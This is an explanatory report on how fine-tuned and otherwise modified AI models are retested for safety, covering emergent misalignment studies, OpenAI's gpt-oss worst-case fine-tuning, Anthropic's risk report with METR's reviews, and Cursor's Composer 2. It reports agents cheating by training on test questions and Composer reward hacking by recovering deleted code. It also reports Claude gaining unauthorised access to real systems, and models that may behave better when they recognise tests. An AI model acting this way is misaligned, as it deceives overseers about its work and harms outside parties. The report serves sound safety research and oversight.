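Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and it was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona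 Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on four open-weight models, with strengthening a single feature raising the rate of misaligned answers to as high as 62%.

This is good evidence that such features can cause the behaviour, but a single shared feature probably doesn't explain every case. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the internal changes that different datasets produce. The changes in models trained on bad advice resembled one another, but had little in common with those in models trained on insecure code. Suppressing the change found in a model trained on insecure code even made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because researchers have tested each explanation on a different mix of models and data.

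The internal features may also be useful for testing. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers to their ordinary questions. But the researchers had access to GPT-4o's internals and to a sample of the text it had learned from. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4o through OpenAI's API has neither, so OpenAI is much better placed to run this check on its customers' versions.

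### Fourteen models from Hugging Face

In all these experiments the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead examined models that other people had modified and published on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi, who work at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, were concerned with organisations that download such models without knowing how they were made.

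The two researchers began with four popular small models, from which other users had made about 2,700 tagged derivatives. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each one's documentation described its task, training method, data and safety, and the researchers chose a varied selection from the best-documented. The main study used nine models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family. One model in each family is the official instruction-following version, which serves as the reference for the other eight Llama models and four Qwen models.

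The table shows how much each model's scores differ from its reference's, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. A minus sign always means a worse result. The last column covers harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse.

| Model | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama family** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B (before instruction training) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
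| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (calling other software) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct (programming) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent (cybersecurity) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated (refusals removed on purpose) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC (calling other software) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (following instructions) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
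| **Qwen family** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder (programming) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful (harmful training data) | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard (screening content) | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (calling other software) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

The Llama models' scores for resisting harmful requests fell by 4.9 points on average. The largest loss was in the model that Meta released without instruction training, which is an earlier stage of the reference model, not a modification of it. The other seven lost 3.1 points on average. The Qwen models showed no average loss, but their scores for accepting harmless requests fell by 20.1 points on average. The Qwen model for calling other software seems to have resisted more harmful requests largely because it refused more requests of every kind.

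Vikhr-Instruct and CyberXP_Agent had the best results, both scoring higher than their reference when averaged over these three measures and a fourth for general ability. Training a model to call other software did little damage to its resistance to harmful requests in two cases out of three. But the purpose of a modification was a poor predictor of its effect, since one programming model lost 3.1 points and the other 13.5. Han and Takahashi also found that safety notes in a model's documentation were of little use in predicting its score.

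Some of the figures are odd enough to raise doubts about the measurements. The model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, far less than Sushi-Coder. Three AI judges marked the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. The majority sometimes counted an answer as harmful even though it opened with an apology and a refusal.

Han and Takahashi acknowledge that these averages don't estimate the rate at which fine-tuning damages models on Hugging Face. Their sample was not random, since they chose well-documented models and deliberately included some built to be unsafe. It also covers only two families of very small models. In a supplementary test of larger models, four versions of Llama-3.1-8B gained an average of 1.4 points in resisting harmful requests, while four versions of Qwen3.5-27B lost an average of 2.3 points. The study does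 show that published modifications can differ greatly in safety from their reference model, in either direction.

### Cheap additions that make a model more capable

Modifications can also make a model more capable, which affects capability tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step or having it choose the best of several attempts. It expresses each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". If a modifier's addition raises a model's test score as much as using five times the training compute would have, the gain is 5.

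"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates that most of the techniques whose effects could be measured improved a model as much as increasing its training compute more than 5 times, and some as much as increasing it more than 20 times. Any fine-tuning involved usually took little compute. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, using about 0.1% of the compute of the original training. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates.

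Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also specific to certain tasks. Their figure for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, is above 3,900 for following instructions but zero on many other language tests. A gain of 5 therefore doesn't make a model five times more dangerous, or even more capable in general. The gains are still a problem for legislation such as SB 1047 and SB 53, which uses training compute to decide which models need attention, because an inexpensive addition could let a model below the threshold match one above it at a particular dangerous task.

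A newer estimate concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude with each other. The central estimate is a gain of about 10 on some mathematics and science tests, for probably less than 20% more training compute. The plausible range is 1 to 100, partly because outsiders have to guess which model each reasoning model came from. For Claude, roughly half of the gain came from letting the model think longer before answering, which a deployer can sometimes do by changing a setting.

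OpenAI and Anthropic made those improvements themselves, with far more money and expertise than most modifiers have. But modification is becoming easier. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave AI agents a small, unfinished language model, one processor and ten hours, and asked them to train it for a particular test. The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own finished versions averaged 51.1%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 32.9% for an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. On narrow tasks, an agent sometimes beat the developer's own version. Agents also sometimes cheated, for example by training on the test questions, so a person who delegates this work may not know what went into the model.

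An original developer can prepare for some of this. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its own open-weight model before release to see how dangerous others could make it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer": introducing protective measures before a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. This is sensible, but the developer has to choose the buffer's size without knowing what people will invent after release.

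### Who can retest a modified model

Once someone fine-tunes a model, the old test results are only indirect evidence about the new version, and they are better evidence for some properties than for others. A general model that knows little virology is unlikely to learn much about it from several thousand doctors' notes, so the original capability test may still be a fair guide to what the fine-tuned version can do. Refusals are less predictable, and even a model that refused every request in the original test could stop refusing after fine-tuning.

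Retesting would be less urgent if developers could train safeguards that survived modification, but the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. Researchers had proposed dozens of defences but tested them in ways that were hard to compare, so *TamperBench* (2026) compared 21 open-weight models, some with special defences. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the original training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined one prominent example and concluded that this may add little or no resistance to later fine-tuning.

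Someone therefore has to test the modified version, which requires access to it. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the new version stays on the original developer's servers, so the developer could rerun its refusal tests on every customer's version. With open weights, the original developer may never learn that the new version exists. Even when the modifier is well known, as Cursor was when it built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, the original developer cannot test the new version until it exists. Usually only the modifier can test it before people start using it.

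A company that modifies a model may not realise that it should test the model's safety again. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a well-behaved model into a tutor for high-school students. The company trusts the original safety training, its own data is harmless, and the tutor teaches well. In its ordinary work, the company would not discover that the tutor now answers requests the original model refused.

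A company that can fine-tune a model can usually run a basic retest of a few thousand questions, since public sets of harmful requests exist and another model can grade the answers. Choosing the questions is harder. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the verdict on a fine-tuned model can change with the set of questions and with the judge that grades the answers. For example, research on emergent misalignment typically relies on eight questions from the original study or on an extended set of 56. Domingues and colleagues found that their models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those eight questions, yet had become noticeably more discriminatory.

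A more serious difficulty is that the misbehaviour may appear only when a question resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. But when the researchers told it they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They also fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when they asked for answers to the same questions in a template that looked like computer code, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational"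 control data from the original study did misbehave if the questions contained similar cues.

This gives the modifier an advantage over everyone else, because it knows what was in its data. The notes company could put its test questions inside text that looks like a consultation transcript, which the original developer would have little reason to try. A standard set of questions may even exclude the relevant ones. Domingues and colleagues leave out questions about the training data's subject because they want to measure how far misbehaviour spreads beyond it. The original developer, however, knows which harmful requests it tested and how the unmodified model answered them. If it published the questions and results, a modifier could run the same test, see what had changed, and add questions of its own.

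Someone who modifies a model and finds a problem can sometimes repair it with a little more training, but each repair is another modification. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on between 120 and 200 examples of secure code, and its malicious answers to their test questions almost disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues showed that such a result can be misleading. They took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models then passed the usual questions but still misbehaved when a question contained coding cues.

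Han and Takahashi's alternative requires no further training. They use the official version of a model to derive a small adjustment to the weights, which anyone can then apply to other versions in the same family. The original developer could prepare such a patch once for everyone who modifies its model. The patch raised the Llama models' average resistance to harmful requests by 8.5 points, to slightly above that of the official version. But three of the eight models scored worse on the average of all four measures, and the versions of Qwen3.5-27B became more likely to refuse harmless requests. For high-stakes uses, Han and Takahashi recommend testing a model both with and without the patch before releasing it.

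## Developers testing their own models: OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's risk report

An original developer can test some of the modifications others are likely to make by making them itself first. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how dangerous it had become. A year later Anthropic estimated the risk from its own closed models, which nobody else could examine in full. Both companies had far more information than any outsider and a commercial interest in the results.

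### OpenAI as its own attacker

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker will remove the refusals first. They therefore removed the refusals themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch.

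The researchers first removed the model's refusals, which hardly affected its other abilities. They then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another in cybersecurity, with a large set of hacking challenges.

OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold called High. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating a known biological threat. Measuring this directly would mean watching novices work in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues instead tested the altered gpt-oss on sets of questions and compared its scores with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. For biology, they also tested three open-weight models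 from other developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what an attacker could already download.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
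| Written questions on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

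The results on the written questions show why a refusal test would have been misleading. The version of gpt-oss with its refusals intact scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The altered version was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

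The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches too early. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

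OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This conclusion looks safe in cybersecurity, but the margin was smaller in biology because the altered model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. In July 2025, the company began treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

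OpenAI also used outside reviewers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run the four tests in the table. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. The model card lists which recommendations OpenAI implemented and which it did not adopt. However, METR's review was narrow by design. OpenAI set the guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account.

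### What OpenAI could and could not find out

Few downstream modifiers could have carried out this study. OpenAI used the training software it uses for its own reasoning models and data it had collected for other products. For one test, biologists with doctorates wrote laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. The researchers chose 52 of these, and 12 experts answered questions about them to provide a human score for comparison.

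OpenAI also knew what was in gpt-oss's training data. It had roughly halved several biology-related datasets, and Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether this had made the model less capable in biology. They removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and compared its biology scores with those of gpt-oss. The scores were about the same, so the reduction had apparently achieved little. An outsider with only the gpt-oss weights could not have made this comparison.

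The timing mattered at least as much, since OpenAI ran the tests while it could still cancel the release.

But a failed attempt to make a model dangerous proves less than a successful one. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was fairly small and had gaps; for example, it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Someone with better data or a method invented in 2026 might get further. OpenAI's strong training tools make this less likely, at least for attackers working at about the same time, but the study cannot establish an upper limit on what people will do with gpt-oss years later.

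The researchers left out AI self-improvement, one of the three fields in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far from High in that field and unlikely to get there with a little more training. They also tested for deliberate misuse, so the results don't measure the accidental damage that ordinary fine-tuning can do.

The researchers recognise a further weakness in the comparison with other open-weight models. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of releases could reach High without any single release looking like a large step. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. They also hoped that other developers would use their method before releasing weights. Not every developer publishes such tests. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the published safety tests came from outsiders, including governments.

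### Anthropic's estimate of its own risk

Nobody outside the company can try the same experiment on a closed model, or read the records of what the model does for the company's own staff, so the public depends heavily on the developer's account. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long risk report covering several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

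Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing) and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most cases. These safeguards include automated monitoring of how its staff use the models, reviews of code changes, and closed-off working environments for the models. The company lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual.

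Outsiders, including customers testing Claude through the API, could not have discovered much of what Anthropic disclosed. The report covers an unreleased "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than the company's best public model and which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic also admitted a serious lapse with its filters against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

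However, Anthropic's knowledge of its own models has gaps. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found them in August, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. No outsider could have searched on that scale. But Anthropic had overlooked the January incident in its own records for seven months, and found it only because staff were gathering material to share with METR, an outside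 organization.

### What METR saw

METR's work on Anthropic's models in 2026 shows how much an outside reviewer's conclusions depend on access. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, mostly through the API. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. The tasks were therefore too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate weeks-long research projects, but it based this partly on past trends and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

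In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examines that section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version of the report, ran no tests of their own, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

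The reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters. If training has made the models trustworthy, or monitoring would catch them, the risk may stay low as the models improve. But if the models are not yet able to cause a catastrophe, it could rise with the next one. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic itself, as quoted by Axios, admitted it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

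The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission concerned an important part of the argument, because monitoring is one of the safeguards that Anthropic expects to prevent a catastrophe if a model turns out to be misaligned.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the risk of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model and counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed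 based on the evidence in the report alone.

Both reviews therefore found the developer's conclusion plausible but inadequately supported. A developer may well know more than it has written down, so a weak report does not prove poor judgement, but other people can check only the evidence they are given.

### Closer access and heavier redaction

METR had much better access from August to October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The study drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that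 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

This time the public saw much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table describing in general terms what it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the redacted evidence. By contrast, Anthropic had removed nothing from the October review, although it had the right to redact or even veto it.

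Deep access can come without heavy redaction. Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The later study covered subjects with higher commercial stakes, such as how fast a company's algorithms were improving.

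Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research was true, but it left out how close the company's estimate was to a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a factor of 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible.

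In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic controlled most of the evidence for deciding whether they had.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for keeping some safety information private because it could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. The company said the November redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

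The security argument is strong in some cases. OpenAI described its attack on gpt-oss only in general terms and did not release the altered models. Publishing the method or the weights would have given attackers what the study was meant to warn about. The trade-secret argument is harder to assess. Anthropic can reasonably worry that sharing its methods would speed up a race it considers dangerous, but the same secrecy protects its lead over competitors. An outsider cannot tell from a blacked-out passage which reason was decisive.

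Access to a developer's internal systems can still uncover practical faults that a public report would miss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

### The developer's interest in the answer

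Developers can evidently look for problems in their own models, and act on them, despite a commercial interest in favorable results. Anthropic sells access to models of the kind it was rating, and it filed to go public two months after the August report, so it had a commercial reason to avoid a worse rating. But it raised its risk estimate and disclosed failures that no outsider would have found. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

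It may have more influence on how a company explains its findings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One concerns a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed Claude's break-ins to the misconfiguration and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter. An independent investigator might have explained the break-ins the same way, but would have had less to gain from doing so.

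Calvin also objected that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended that change as necessary for flexibility, but accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. He added that the company had taken many safety measures, such as its strict biological safeguards, at considerable commercial cost. Mowshowitz agrees these measures were costly, but thinks Anthropic had to take some of them for other reasons.

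An outside reviewer can correct for the developer's interest only if it doesn't share that interest. METR received no compensation from Anthropic for the autumn study except free use of the company's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that such precautions are insufficient. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

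The last objection is the most serious for these reviews, because even a fully independent METR would see only what Anthropic agreed to show it. During the autumn study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could report this but could not insist on the check. It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

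## Kimi and Composer 2: open-weight models whose published safety tests came from outsiders

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but outsiders usually get the weights only when the public does. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has released several of the most capable open-weight models under the name Kimi. Much of the public evidence about their safety comes from governments, independent researchers and other companies. The American company Cursor heavily retrained one of these models and sold the result to programmers under its own name.

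### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor makes a coding program in which an AI agent reads and edits the customer's code, runs commands and searches the web. On March 19, 2026, it launched Composer 2, a coding model that it described as "frontier-level" and sold cheaply. The launch post didn't mention that Composer 2 was built on another company's model. Users then spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor confirmed that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

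Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. It said that Cursor's access to the model was part of an authorised commercial partnership and came through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others to train and run. It is unclear from the statement whether Moonshot saw or tested Composer 2 before the launch.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company changed Kimi K2.5. Cursor first continued the model's basic training on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, giving the model software tasks in simulated copies of Cursor's product and rewarding good solutions. This adjusted all of the model's weights.

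Composer 2 was a far larger modification than ordinary fine-tuning. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind it came from the base model, so Cursor used roughly three times as much compute as had gone into Kimi K2.5. For Composer 2.5, a later model built from the same Kimi weights, Cursor's own share of the compute was 85%, according to its *Composer* page. The size of that share matters for the European Union's rule on modified models.

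Each company's share of the compute is a poor guide to where a particular risk came from. Cursor used its share mainly for programming, so any knowledge of virology in Composer 2, for example, probably comes mostly from Moonshot's training. Cursor's training contributed much more to the model's skill at working through a large codebase, as the scores show.

| Test, as run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
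|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairs to public software) | 65.1 | 73.7 |

The gain on the last test, SWE-bench Multilingual, may come mostly from the set-up. Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, almost the same as Composer 2's, and Cursor describes the two models as similar on this test. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot reported 50.8, and Composer 2 still clearly improves on that. The gain is largest on CursorBench, but that test also most resembles Composer 2's training.

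### What Cursor tested

Cursor considered three open-weight models as a base: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 from Z.AI and DeepSeek V3.2. It compared how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted the text of Cursor's private code. Kimi did best on the first comparison and DeepSeek on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on the company's systems, and none of the published criteria concerned safety.

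Cursor put the finished model through more varied tests. Besides running the coding benchmarks, it checked how Composer 2 handled ambiguous requests and interruptions from users, whether it followed instructions, and how good its code and comments were. Cursor also checked whether the model would start editing code when a question called for an answer instead. The tests it ran during training used a copy of the live product, so the model had the same tools and instructions as it would have with customers. These are good application tests, and Moonshot could not have run them because it had neither Cursor's product nor the records of how Cursor's engineers work.

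But the report contains no tests for misuse, such as whether Composer 2 will write malware on request, or for misalignment. Its appendices cover the contributors, the choice of base model and sample coding tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's launch post for the next model, has no misuse tests either. Cursor may have run some without publishing them.

This is a significant gap for a coding model, because many of the skills used to repair software are also useful for attacking it. Cursor's training might have made the model much better at writing attacks, or hardly better at all. OpenAI's gpt-oss gained little hacking ability when the company deliberately trained it on hacking challenges, but that is weak evidence about a different model that was retrained much more heavily. Cursor could have measured the change directly, since it had both Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 before anyone else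 had seen Composer 2. It could also have checked whether retraining had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which sometimes happens even when the training data is harmless.

Commercial coding tests give a company little reason to look for this, and can even penalise caution. When Cursor ran Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored each refusal as zero. That is fair in a test of useful work, since a refused task gives the customer nothing, but a company that picks its models by such scores will tend to favour models that refuse less.

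Cursor did publish one finding relevant to misalignment. While training Composer 2.5, it removed features from working programs and asked the model to rebuild them, using automatic tests to check the result. The model sometimes found workarounds. In one case it figured out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code. In another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct software it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor noticed this with monitoring agents and described it as a sign that training on this scale needs increasing care.

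This kind of behaviour, called reward hacking, is much easier to see during training than afterwards. Cursor knew which solutions it had intended and could read the model's attempts. Moonshot could see none of this, and a customer with only the finished model would have to guess what to look for. Cursor also restricted internet access from Composer 2's training environments to limit any effect on the outside world. Claude's break-ins during badly configured cybersecurity tests show why this precaution is sensible.

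Composer's frequent changes also make it difficult for outsiders to test. Cursor says it deploys a version, uses customers' real interactions as a reward signal, and releases improved versions several times a day. An evaluator who spent three weeks on one version would be reporting on a model that customers had long stopped using. Only Cursor can test as quickly as it makes changes. Even Cursor can't run a full set of dangerous-capability tests several times a day, but it could run a short refusal test on each version and save the longer tests for major releases.

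Composer 2.5 is available only inside Cursor's products, so others can test how it behaves there but can't examine its weights. The name of its base model is therefore important safety information. People who know that Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5 can look up what outsiders found in Kimi and check whether it still holds, which they would have no reason to do if they believed Cursor had trained the model from scratch. Cursor named the base in the 2.5 announcement, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that the company has not disclosed the data it added.

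This division of work may not last, because Cursor has been training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor would be both the original developer and the deployer of that model, and could no longer leave the general tests to another company.

### Who tested Kimi K2.5

Moonshot appears to have published no safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 when it released the weights in January 2026. Outside researchers Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* in April, according to the references in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026). By then Cursor had chosen the model, retrained it and released it to customers. Outsiders can fill a gap in the public evidence, but a builder who starts work in the first weeks after a release has to go without their results or run the tests itself.

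The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had evaluated an earlier model in the series, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyberattack, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI found only a modest improvement over an older DeepSeek model, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese. An American agency has an evident interest in how far Chinese models have advanced and whether they follow their government's line, so these were reasonable things to measure. But a company like Cursor would have more pressing questions before it retrained a model.

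Hosting companies also have a reason to test these models, since they rent them to customers who may ask whether the models are safe. In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* on its own blog, having paid Superagent.sh to do the study. A host can test the exact copy it serves, with its own settings, but a company that sells hosting also gains if the open models do well.

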